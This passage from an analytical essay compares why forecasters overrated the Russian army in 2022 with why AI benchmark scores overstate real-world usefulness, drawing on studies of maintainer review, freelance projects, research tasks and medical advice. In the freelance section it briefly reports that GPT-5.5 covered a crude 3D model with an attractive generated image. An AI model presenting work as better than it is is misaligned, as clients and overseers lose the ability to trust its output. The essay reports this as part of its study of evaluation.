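Analysts who counted battalion tactical groups also treated very different units as equal. In April 2022 one group in eastern Ukraine had six tanks and about 400 people, while another nearby had 14 tanks and about 800. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found that Russian headquarters made the same mistake as outside analysts, giving similar tasks to groups of such different strength.

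Losses also had disproportionate effects. On 22 April one group lost 240 soldiers killed, 11 infantry fighting vehicles, four tanks and six artillery pieces. Although this was at most 30% of its initial strength and many of its supporting elements were intact, the group could no longer do its job. Kofman and Lee conclude that Russia would probably have been better off with fewer groups at full strength. Its army would then have fought better, despite looking weaker in the tallies.

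They are less convinced by one of Berrier's explanations, the lack of a corps of non-commissioned officers. Ukraine had barely begun to build one itself, and Russian platoons were so small that a lieutenant often led no more soldiers than an American sergeant would. Zabrodskyi and colleagues consider junior leadership more important. About half the members of a typical group, and its commanders, had hardly met before it was assembled, and there were too few experienced sergeants to hold it together. The comparison with Ukraine suggests that the lack of sergeants cannot explain the result alone, although it may have done more damage in units where many soldiers hardly knew each other.

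### Aircraft and control of the sky

Russia normally kept about 300 modern combat aircraft within range of Ukraine and moved in more before the invasion. More than a week into the war, the aircraft were flying only singly or in pairs, at low altitude and mostly at night. Airpower specialist Justin Bronk tried to explain why in RUSI's *Is the Russian Air Force Actually Incapable of Complex Air Operations?* He admitted that analysts, including himself, had tended to focus on Russia's impressive new equipment.

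To control the sky, an air force must first suppress or destroy the enemy's anti-aircraft missiles. Launchers mounted on vehicles are hard to find because their crews can keep the radar switched off, fire suddenly and drive away. RUSI's *Getting Serious About SEAD* (suppression of enemy air defences), also by Bronk, describes how American forces attack them. A large formation heads for a target the defenders must protect, which forces them to turn on their radars. Some aircraft jam the radars, some fire missiles that home in on them, and others destroy the launchers. Fighters protect the formation and tankers refuel it. Intelligence staff have to map the defences beforehand and check the damage afterwards so that planners can prepare the next attack.

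Russia owned much of the equipment needed for large, coordinated air attacks but had seldom practised using it together. Most of its pilots flew about 100 hours a year or less, around half as much as most NATO pilots, and spent many of those hours on simple tasks such as navigation or dropping unguided bombs on open ranges. In Syria they had flown in small formations. Western pilots train to hit a target within five to ten seconds of the planned time, so that dozens of aircraft can attack in sequence.

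Planning was also poor. In the first 48 hours, Russia struck about 75% of Ukraine's fixed air-defence sites but only about 10% of its mobile ones. When planners learned that a launcher had moved, they added the new position to the target list without removing the old one, and they tended to assume that their strikes had succeeded. The surviving launchers made flying high dangerous. Russian pilots therefore flew low, where Ukrainian soldiers could hit them with shoulder-fired missiles, and Russia lost at least ten jets in the first week of March.

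Bronk's explanation, which he called tentative, needs some correction. According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, the Russians began sending larger formations against the launchers on about the third day. But aircraft and helicopters hunting at low level suffered heavy losses, and Russian flights gradually stopped going as far into Ukraine. The air force could evidently assemble larger formations, but they were not effective enough.

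Ukrainian assessments put the number of fully trained and current Russian pilots at fewer than 100. If that is right, Russia had at least three modern aircraft within range for each of these pilots, though an enemy's estimate deserves some caution. Another hundred aircraft would have made Russia's advantage look larger but added few useful flights. In 2022 Bronk judged that no NATO air force except the American one could carry out such a campaign alone, so anyone judging by aircraft numbers would have overrated most of Europe's air forces too.

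### When the scarcest part sets the output

In each of these cases, Russia had plenty of one thing but too little of something else needed to use it. Economists model this with a formula in which output depends only on the scarcest input. If a battalion needs 10 tanks, 60 infantry and 20 truckloads of supplies for a day of fighting, the number of battalions that can fight is the smallest of tanks/10, infantry/60 and truckloads/20. The figures below are invented.

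| | Available | Needed by each battalion | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 300 | 10 | 30 battalions |
| Infantry | 900 | 60 | 15 battalions |
| Truckloads a day | 200 | 20 | 10 battalions |

This army can send only 10 battalions into battle because its trucks can't supply more. Buying 300 more tanks would not change that. Another 100 truckloads a day would let it send 15, but beyond that, more trucks would not help without more infantry. If the front instead moves from 45 to 90 miles away, the trucks deliver a third less and can supply only six battalions, even though the army has the same units and equipment.

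An analyst who counts only tanks will expect 30 battalions. One who averages the three rows will expect 18, which is still far too many, and will raise the estimate to 28 if the army doubles its tanks. Considering more factors therefore does not help much if the analyst lets a surplus of one make up for a shortage of another.

Real shortages are rarely as rigid as the formula implies. Russia pressed civilian trucks into service and used riot police as infantry, though some of the police arrived in vehicles with little or no armour. The formula also leaves out the harm that surplus equipment can do. Every extra tank on the road to Kyiv burned fuel and took up space that a supply truck needed.

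AI training follows a milder version of this rule. By the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model trained on as little text as Gopher would have a loss of about 1.94, no better than that of the much smaller Chinchilla. A similar limit may apply when people use the models, for instance if a company's programmers can produce code faster than anyone can check it. But developers can use small training runs to find the right balance of model size and text before they pay for a large run, and the Russian army had no comparable test.

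### What specialists knew

Renz disputes the charge that experts on the Russian military overlooked such weaknesses. They had reported problems with logistics, manpower and morale during Russia's limited operations in eastern Ukraine from 2014, but they could not measure the combined effect. Renz compares this with the end of the Soviet Union, when many scholars had described serious flaws in the system but had not put them together into a forecast of its collapse. Russia had also achieved what it wanted in Crimea and Syria despite poor morale and leadership.

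The invented army shows why this is a reasonable defence. Suppose an analyst knows that supplies are the weak point but can say only that the trucks will deliver between 100 and 400 loads a day. The forecast is then 5 to 15 battalions, a range that might cover both defeat and victory. The task also matters, because an army with enough drivers and infantry for ten battalions will look excellent in a war that needs ten, but its success would be little evidence of how it would do in a war that needs a hundred.

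Kofman and Lee's experience supports Renz. Specialists knew that Russia was spreading its soldiers thinly over new units, but Kofman and Lee had not realised how fragile the force was. The best evidence, the captured documents and leaked lists, appeared only after the invasion, and some of the cuts were probably less than three years old.

Still, some of the limits were visible beforehand. Anyone could have compared the growth in battalion tactical groups with the nearly constant number of contract soldiers, and Vershinin had published the calculations on supply trucks. Renz concedes that after 2014 think tanks wrote far more about Russian technology than about logistics or command. Analysts who paid more attention to these subjects would probably still not have known who would win, but they would have had good reason to doubt that Kyiv had only a 10% chance of holding out.

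## From benchmark score to useful work

Analysts who knew that the Russian army was short of truck drivers and infantry still could not tell how badly these shortages would hurt it. Forecasters have similar difficulty predicting from an AI model's benchmark score how useful it will be in a job. Benchmarks normally test separate, well-described tasks, whereas in a job the tasks depend on one another, the instructions are incomplete, and someone has to trust the result enough to use it. Measuring the effect of the army's shortages required a war, but AI researchers can measure the gap between scores and usefulness by giving models realistic work and having people judge the results. They have done this for software, freelance projects, research and medical advice, and the gaps they found vary widely.

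### How errors build up over a long task

An error rate per step that rarely spoils a 20-step problem can spoil most longer tasks. If a model gets each of *n* steps right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability *q*^*n*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
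| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Models that score 99% and 99.9% on a test of single steps look almost equal. On tasks of 100 steps, the first fails most of the time and the second succeeds nine times in ten. A model with a high score can therefore look ready for long jobs that it will usually fail, and a gain of less than one percentage point can make it ready for them.

The formula assumes that nobody corrects errors. If the model, or a program that runs its code, catches and repairs nine errors in ten, a 99% success rate per step leaves an error in only one step in 1,000, and the model completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Checking only the finished product can work just as well if failed attempts take little time or money. When each attempt has a 37% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 90% of the time, though this is little help to someone who cannot tell which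 one is right.

The formula also assumes all tasks are equally hard. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half. It still averages 99% per step, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, because its errors are concentrated in tasks it would mostly fail anyway.

METR's data suggest that success does fall more slowly with task length than the formula implies. If every extra minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, a model's 80% time horizon would be 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter, so the success rate declines over a wider range of task lengths. Applying the formula to a model's 50% horizon will therefore underestimate its success on much longer tasks and overestimate it on much shorter ones.

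### Code that passes the tests

Anyone can propose a change to a public software project, but one of the maintainers responsible for its code has to accept it. SWE-bench Verified takes its bugs from such projects and uses automatic tests in place of the maintainer's decision. METR has twice examined what those tests miss.

In a small 2025 study, METR's staff reviewed attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 18 tasks from large public software projects. About 38% of the attempts passed the tests, but the reviewers thought none was ready to use as it stood. The tasks were large, and people had changed an average of more than 500 lines of code to complete each one. The reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers.

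For a follow-up in March 2026, METR recruited real maintainers and used much smaller changes, averaging about 17 lines. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The fixes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so an approval rate of 34% would become a score of 50%.

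After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half the fixes that passed those tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. Nearly a third of that comes from the maintainers' strictness or inconsistency, which also affected human work, so leaving out the human fixes would have made the models look worse than they were.

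Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4's main improvement over its predecessor was that more of its fixes worked, though these still fell short on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved the quality.

The models had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would have heard the maintainer's objections and revised the fix. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems, and does not conclude that models are incapable of meeting maintainers' standards. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old. Still, the study shows that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified did not mean a model could resolve 60% of a project's bugs unaided. This may help explain why experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools in METR's early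 2025 trial.

The evidence that the gap was growing is weak. Approval by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But when METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

Automatic tests can also reject good work, partly because, as OpenAI points out, programmers write them to confirm one particular change. METR checked 27 problems and found only one where the tests rejected a fix that a maintainer would have accepted. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified found faulty tests far more often, but it covered only problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve reliably, where faulty tests are likely to be more common.

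### Freelance projects

Most paid work has no automatic tests, and a client decides whether the result is good enough. The Remote Labor Index is designed to reproduce that decision. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), at the Center for AI Safety (an American nonprofit) and Scale AI, built it from projects that freelancers had already completed, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan.

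Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 projects in 23 categories of work from the freelance website Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three trained evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

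The best agent in the original study, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The highest rates on Scale Labs' current leaderboard are above 20%. The middle column of the table converts the published rates into numbers of projects.

| Agent or model | Projects accepted, out of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
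| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% |

The top two models differ by only one project. Even if the 240 projects were a random sample of freelance work, the 21.3% would have a 95% margin of error of about five points either way. The rise from 2.5% is far too large to be due to chance.

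Better models were probably not the only cause of the rise. Agents in the original tests could spend at most $30 on each project. The limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports the results for Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Those agents had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent played a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center found that this improved results, since agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The reviews allowed errors to be caught before the real client saw them, which is also the remedy for the 100-step task.

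A higher budget is a fair way to find out what a model can do, but the added cost affects whether anyone would use it. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on each of the 240 projects, the 38 accepted ones would have cost about $950 each, more than the freelancers' average price of $633. The actual cost was lower because the model finished most projects within the limit. A sensible customer would also give the model only the kinds of work it does well. In the early tests, agents did best at audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

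Most of the early failures were basic. Evaluators found amateurish work in 45.6% of failed projects and incomplete work in 35.7%, and some projects had both problems. Another problem, found in 17.6%, was technical faults such as empty or corrupt files. Newer models' mistakes can be harder to spot. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to make a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, so it used an image generator to make the picture instead. The picture was attractive and would have impressed someone who didn't look at the 3D model.

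The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI agent, which would have made the test much cheaper. After being tuned to match human verdicts on older models, the agent gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human evaluators. For Opus 4.8 the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The agent ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a developer could use it to see whether a new version was better than the last. But a forecaster who relied on its scores would have overestimated the automation rate by a factor of two to three.

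The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, so the Center for AI Safety rejected the time-horizon method for this kind of work. The models couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only a few minutes to finish some jobs that take people hours. So the working-week horizon that METR measured in November doesn't mean that a model can do half of all jobs that take a person a week.

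### How the choice of work changes the answer

GPT-6 Astra's automation rate of 20.8% on the freelance projects is far below its other results. The model saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath and scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on a revised version of SWE-bench Pro. But these tests cover mathematics, puzzles and programming, while many of the freelance projects need video, sound or 3D design. Much of the gap therefore comes from the kind of work rather than from a difference between tests and real use.

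GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, shows how much the selection of tasks matters even within professional work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a person's, without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in just under 48% of comparisons. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%.

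On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.2 met a similar standard in 2.5% of projects, so the two estimates differ by a factor of 28. OpenAI and Scale Labs did not run the model identically, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. GDPval tasks mainly require documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models produce well, and they come with detailed instructions. They are also shorter, averaging about seven hours, but length made no difference on the Remote Labor Index, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

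Analysts of the Russian army had a similar choice between national totals and the force at the border, and the different counts led to very different forecasts. One count was clearly more relevant to the war, but neither benchmark is a better sample of work in general. An accountancy firm would learn more from GDPval and an animation studio more from the Remote Labor Index.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and a third, APEX-Agents, for Epoch AI. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that even high scores would not show that AI could take over a whole occupation, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client, though many freelancers would consider such contact a large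 part of the job.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has come closer to measuring real use by tracking how well its agents do tasks that its own researchers give them. It published estimates in September and November in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

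| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In these figures, success also falls more slowly than a constant error rate would imply. At a constant rate, an agent that completes 46% of tasks of one length would complete 0.46², or 21%, of tasks twice as long, but the October figure is 35%. The comparison is rough, since the longer tasks may be of a different kind.

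The type of task made more difference than its length. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Writing that code probably leaves more ways to fail, because the code has to work correctly and quickly within a large existing system, while monitoring a run means watching known measurements for signs of trouble.

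These are tasks that people wanted done, so the success rates are better evidence of usefulness than most benchmark scores. But the rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. They would rise even if the agents stayed the same, provided researchers learned which jobs suit them, and they would understate the agents' improvement if growing confidence led researchers to delegate harder jobs. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work, which suggests that the agents may have improved more than the figures indicate.

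The September report also says that OpenAI used an AI system to judge outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November estimates used the same method, these omissions could matter a good deal. For example, if one task in five had an uncertain outcome, a success rate of 46% among the others would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 37% to 57%. Automatic judges can also score work too highly, as one did with new models' freelance work, although a research task more often leaves a clear record of whether the code ran.

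Human help was still important for longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. Crediting those successes to the agents alone would have more than doubled their apparent rate of unaided success.

OpenAI's staff use the agents heavily. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports daily bills of up to $23,000. Such heavy use suggests that staff find some value in the agents. But these figures measure inputs, and OpenAI itself warns that measures such as lines of code are easy to collect and hard to interpret. Its researchers also ran more experiments in 2026, but they had more computing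 power as well as better agents.

People still mostly decided what to work on. High-level planning accounted for very little of the agents' output at OpenAI. METR's results also suggest this limit. For the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training models by rewarding correct answers is much harder when it takes months to learn whether a research idea was good.

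### When people have to use the model

In all these tests, the model received the relevant information in writing, but people who ask a chatbot about their health have to decide what to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied the effect of this in a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026).

The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations, drawn from ten that doctors had written. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use.

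| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The models plainly had the medical knowledge, but users failed to benefit from it. They often left out important details, and when a model suggested a relevant condition among others, they did not always pick it out. Russian equipment that depended on trained crews had a similar problem, although the users here were members of the public who had no reason to expect training.

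Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted the problem. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations in which another AI model played the patient did. The exam scores may have measured these models' medical knowledge well, but they had poor predictive validity for use by the public.

The trial has limits. The participants were acting out a description, and someone who is really ill knows more about their own symptoms and has more reason to persist. All three models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. Some current models seem much better at this than others. On HiL-Bench, which tests whether an agent notices that information is missing and asks for it, Scale Labs ranks Meta's Muse Wonder first with 80% and GPT-6 Astra third with 65%. Muse Wonder is well behind the leading models on general benchmarks, so those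 benchmarks are a poor guide to which model will get the right facts from a user. HiL-Bench is also only a test, and a model with a high score on it might not have changed the trial's result.

Simulated users are unreliable in other fields too. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes research on a benchmark in which agents help customers of an online shop. The agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which AI model played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

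Caban argues that such flaws multiply, as errors do over a long task. If the choice of tasks preserves 70% of what a test should measure, the simulated users 80% and the grading 75%, then the test captures at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, of what it should. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb. It is a useful warning against trusting a test just because each part looks fairly good, but the percentages are hard to define, and flaws can partly offset each other, as in SWE-bench Verified.

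Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 examples from medicine, education, law and software of AI systems that did well on standard measures but disappointed in practice. One widely used hospital system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. In education, some tools helped students complete exercises without improving what they remembered later. The collection shows that the problem occurs in several fields, but not how common it is, since Mondal and Bhardwaj were looking for failures. Some of the systems, including the one for sepsis, were much simpler than today's language models.

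### Hurricanes and a rewritten program

Strong results have also carried over to useful work in some cases. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools. On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares the DeepMind model with the center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model was up to 30% more accurate on storms' paths five days ahead and about as good on their strength.

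Part of a season contains few storms, so the exact margin may not last. But the test is almost identical to the use. Developers measure the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions in old weather records, and forecasters want that distance to be small for the next storm. Within five days they know how far off each forecast was. This error doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the forecast, whereas the benefit of medical advice depends on whether the patient understands it. The people in a storm's path do need to understand the forecast, however, and a better one saves lives only if they act on it. The record therefore shows that the model is useful to forecasters, but not how much it helps the public.

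The other case is the conversion of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days with one engineer supervising. A person who carefully read 400 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would need about 167 working days to check the result, so most of the checking must have been automatic.

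A conversion suits automatic checking unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do, so nobody has to decide what the client wanted. Engineers can give both programs the same input and compare the results, and they can reuse tests written for the old version. Sumner is not a neutral witness, having reported on a personal project that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had bought. It will also take longer to learn how easy the new code is to maintain, a quality METR's reviewers often found lacking. Still, an 11-day rewrite of this size is useful work, and nobody would have predicted it from an automation rate near 20%.

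### What the successes have in common

In the hurricane and Bun cases, people could quickly and easily tell whether the output was right, and success did not depend on an untrained user. The medical trial had neither advantage, and it showed the widest gap between a model's results alone and its results in use. Monitoring a training run is more like forecasting hurricanes, and it was among the tasks OpenAI's agents did best.

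This explanation does not cover every case. Code for running models should also be fairly easy to test, but the agents succeeded at it only a quarter of the time. In METR's study, maintainers rejected half of the fixes that had passed automatic tests. Those tests checked whether a bug was gone but not whether the code was readable, and automatic checking helps only to the extent that it covers what the user cares about. Agents also did well at some freelance work that had no automatic check at all, such as making logos. Any list of causes is tentative, because there are so few cases and people noticed them partly because the results were striking.

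How closely a test resembles the intended use seems to matter as well. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 language models' scores on exam questions translated from English with their scores on tests that people had written in Nordic and Baltic languages. After allowing for each model's size and skill in the language, scores on the translated questions helped predict results on Swedish entrance and professional exams, but did not significantly improve predictions for questions about Swedish people and events. The study is only indirect evidence about work, because it compares tests with other tests, and the questions about Sweden also had a different format. It does show that the same score can predict results well for one purpose and be of little use for another.

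The cost of a failed attempt also affects how useful a given success rate is. Suppose a task would take a person *T* hours, a model succeeds with probability *p*, and it takes *c* hours to instruct the model and check its work. If the person does the task after every failure, using the model saves time on average when

*pT* > *c*

For a three-hour task and a success rate of 46%, *pT* is 83 minutes. If instructions and checking take half an hour, the model saves 53 minutes on average, although it fails more often than it succeeds. At a 25% success rate, it saves 15 minutes. Even the 21% automation rate could be worthwhile for an 11.5-hour freelance project if the client needs less than about 2.4 hours to brief the model and recognise a failure. If the checker misses failures and they do damage later, the saving can quickly become a loss.

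A low success rate is therefore less damaging to many uses of AI than it was to the Russian invasion. A programmer can delete a bad fix and start again from the same code. The Russian army could not repeat its advance on Kyiv under the same conditions, because it had lost soldiers and vehicles and the defenders had learned from the first attempt. The comparison is closer for AI in jobs where mistakes are hard to detect or undo, such as advising a patient whether to call an ambulance.

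## Different conditions and an active opponent

Forecasters who expected a quick Russian victory could also point to success in real operations. Russia had seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and from 2015 it helped keep Syria's government in power. Such success is normally better evidence than a troop count or an exercise, but it is a good guide to the next operation only if the conditions are similar, and in war those conditions include an enemy trying to make the plan fail.

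### Crimea, Syria and the Donbas

Russian troops took Crimea quickly, against almost no resistance. Even a weak army would have succeeded there, so the operation showed little about how strong Russia's was. Specialists pointed this out at the time. Dmitry Gorenburg, an American analyst quoted by Renz, wrote in 2014 that the operations "tell us nothing" about how well Russian ground, naval and air units would work together against a capable enemy. Some senior officers were more impressed. General Philip Breedlove, then NATO's supreme commander in Europe, called Russia's use of disinformation "the most amazing information warfare blitzkrieg we have ever seen". Renz considers the methods that worked in 2014 largely irrelevant in 2022.

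In Syria, the Russian air force flew about 9,000 sorties (flights by single aircraft) at an average of 70 to 80 a day, according to Cohen and O'Brien. At that rate, 9,000 sorties would take about four months, so the total probably covers only part of a campaign that lasted years. According to a January 2022 article from RAND, an American research organisation, 92% of Russian pilots had recent combat experience in Syria, but they had little experience of flying through hostile air defences. The article listed flying higher as one of the ways they now protected themselves from shoulder-fired missiles. They lost this protection over Ukraine, where surviving missile launchers forced them to fly low.

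Russia sent few ground troops to Syria, where Syrians did most of the fighting. Analysts in one major news report nevertheless described the forces around Ukraine as "steeled with recent combat experience in Syria".

The war in the Donbas was much more like the 2022 war. It began badly for Ukraine. On 11 July 2014, a short Russian artillery strike near the village of Zelenopillya killed more than 30 soldiers and destroyed two battalions' worth of vehicles. The next month, Ukraine lost hundreds more soldiers at Ilovaisk. It then brought back conscription and rebuilt its army with help from NATO countries. By 2019 it had twice as many artillery battalions as before, and better control systems had cut its guns' deployment time by 80%. Low pay and short contracts made it hard to keep soldiers, but the turnover left many civilians with military experience.

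| | Who fought on Russia's side | Opposition | What the operation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea, 2014 | Russian troops | Almost none | Speed and secrecy |
| Donbas, from 2014 | Separatist militias, with Russian regulars for important attacks | Ukraine's army, on one front | Artillery and attacks on a comparable enemy |
| Syria, from 2015 | Russian aircraft and mostly Syrian ground troops | Fighters with weak air defences | Bombing and long-distance supply |
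| Invasion, 2022 | Nearly the whole Russian army | Ukraine's army and population, on several fronts | All of these at once, on a much larger scale |

Both armies gained experience in the Donbas, but Cohen and O'Brien found that analysts treated it as a Russian strength and gave Ukraine little credit for it. Strachan says analysts discounted Ukraine's experience because the conflict was supposedly "frozen", although soldiers were still dying in it.

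Cohen and O'Brien attribute the absence of a significant Russian offensive in the Donbas after February 2015 mainly to Ukraine's improvement. But they also quote an analysis that Moscow was not seeking a military victory and wanted to keep the conflict going as a means of pressure. If so, the absence of an offensive is weak evidence about either army. The changes in Ukraine's artillery were better evidence, because analysts could have studied them directly.

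Some forecasters based their expectations of Russia on another army's success. The Economist wrote in January 2022 that Russia could perhaps drive to Kyiv as easily as American forces had reached Baghdad in 2003. Cohen and O'Brien object that both the attacker and the defender were different. Russia could not coordinate air attacks as the United States had, and Iraq had been weakened by years of sanctions.

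### How little analysts studied Ukraine

Cohen and O'Brien found that major think tanks had published fewer than five reports that examined a possible war from Ukraine's perspective. All were pessimistic, and all appeared in the last weeks or months before the invasion. Western governments had better information. American, British and Canadian instructors had trained Ukrainian troops for years, but Strachan writes that in Britain the instructors' reports went into a separate file and nobody used them to judge how ready Ukraine was for war.

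Renz agrees that the West knew too little about Ukraine but does not blame specialists on the Russian army. Few of them knew Ukrainian or had the background to study Ukraine's forces. Universities seldom taught the language, and scholars of international relations had long focused on great powers. Renz also cites Biddle's warning that an analyst who treats effectiveness as a property of one army, regardless of its enemy, is studying only half the problem.

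A simple calculation shows why knowing so little about Ukraine's army mattered so much. In Lanchester's square law, the result depends on the ratio of Ukraine's effectiveness, *u*, to Russia's, *r*. Suppose analysts knew *r* to within a factor of 1.2 but *u* only to within a factor of 2. If the two errors are independent, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 2.05. Knowing *r* perfectly would reduce this only to 2, whereas knowing *u* to within a factor of 1.2 would reduce it to about 1.3. By 2022, another report on Russian tanks would therefore have improved forecasts much less than a first serious report on Ukrainian brigades.

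War games also tested different conditions, because most simulated a Russian attack on the Baltic states. In a 2017 RAND exercise, about 27 Russian battalion tactical groups faced 12 lighter NATO battalions, and the Russians advanced on the Baltic capitals. Renz notes that if analysts used such results to predict a war in Ukraine, they were applying them to a very different case.

### A weak army or a bad plan

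After the attack on Kyiv failed, analysts disagreed about whether it had exposed a weak army or wasted a capable one. Foreign Affairs' *How Not to Invade a Nation* (2022) takes the second view and calls the invasion plan "shockingly bad". Commanders should choose the most important objective, give it enough troops and attack in a sensible order. The essay argues that the invasion violated all of these principles, even though Russian officers had inherited them from the Soviet army.

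In *Start with the Political* (2022), Kofman's co-author Jeffrey Edmonds, a former National Security Council official, traces the bad plan to politics. He argues that Putin and his defence minister expected the Ukrainian state to collapse after a small push. They also kept the invasion secret from the units that would carry it out, so staff officers had no time to prepare the kind of coordinated campaign they had trained for, and soldiers suddenly found themselves at war with a capable enemy. If this is the whole explanation, analysts judged the army about right and failed only to foresee how badly its leaders would use it.

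Cohen and O'Brien call this the "I made the right mistake" defence. In one version, the generals wanted three lines of advance instead of five, but Putin and his intelligence service overruled them. Cohen and O'Brien reply that there is no evidence the generals objected. Even with a better plan, the army would still have had supply problems and tactics that exposed armoured columns to ambush. They add that before the war many analysts considered an attack from several directions a Russian strength, because it would force Ukraine to spread out its defenders, and that some of these analysts later called it a mistake.

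The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Edmonds concedes that false political assumptions do "not explain nearly all of the failures", and lists weak command, a timid air force and poor basic skills among the other causes. Dalsjö and colleagues blame both the lack of a proper invasion plan and old defects that reform had hidden without fixing. RUSI's *The Intellectual Failures Behind Russia's Bungled Invasion* treats logistical planning as one of the basic skills the army lacked, so on its account the army's weakness was partly responsible for the bad plan.

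The fighting after April 2022 is a rough test of whether Russia's early failure was due to its plan or its army. Russia now had one commander, shorter supply lines and a smaller front. With these changes its army did advance in the east, which suggests that the first plan was part of the problem. But the advance was slow and casualties were heavy, so the army itself was probably weak too. The test is rough because Russia had lost many soldiers by then and Ukraine was receiving more weapons.

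The distinction matters less to a forecaster than to a historian. Anyone predicting whether Kyiv would fall had to account for both the army and its plan. Someone estimating how well the same army would fight NATO has more reason to separate them, and Edmonds thinks the invasion is a poor guide to such a war.

### A weak model or a poor set-up

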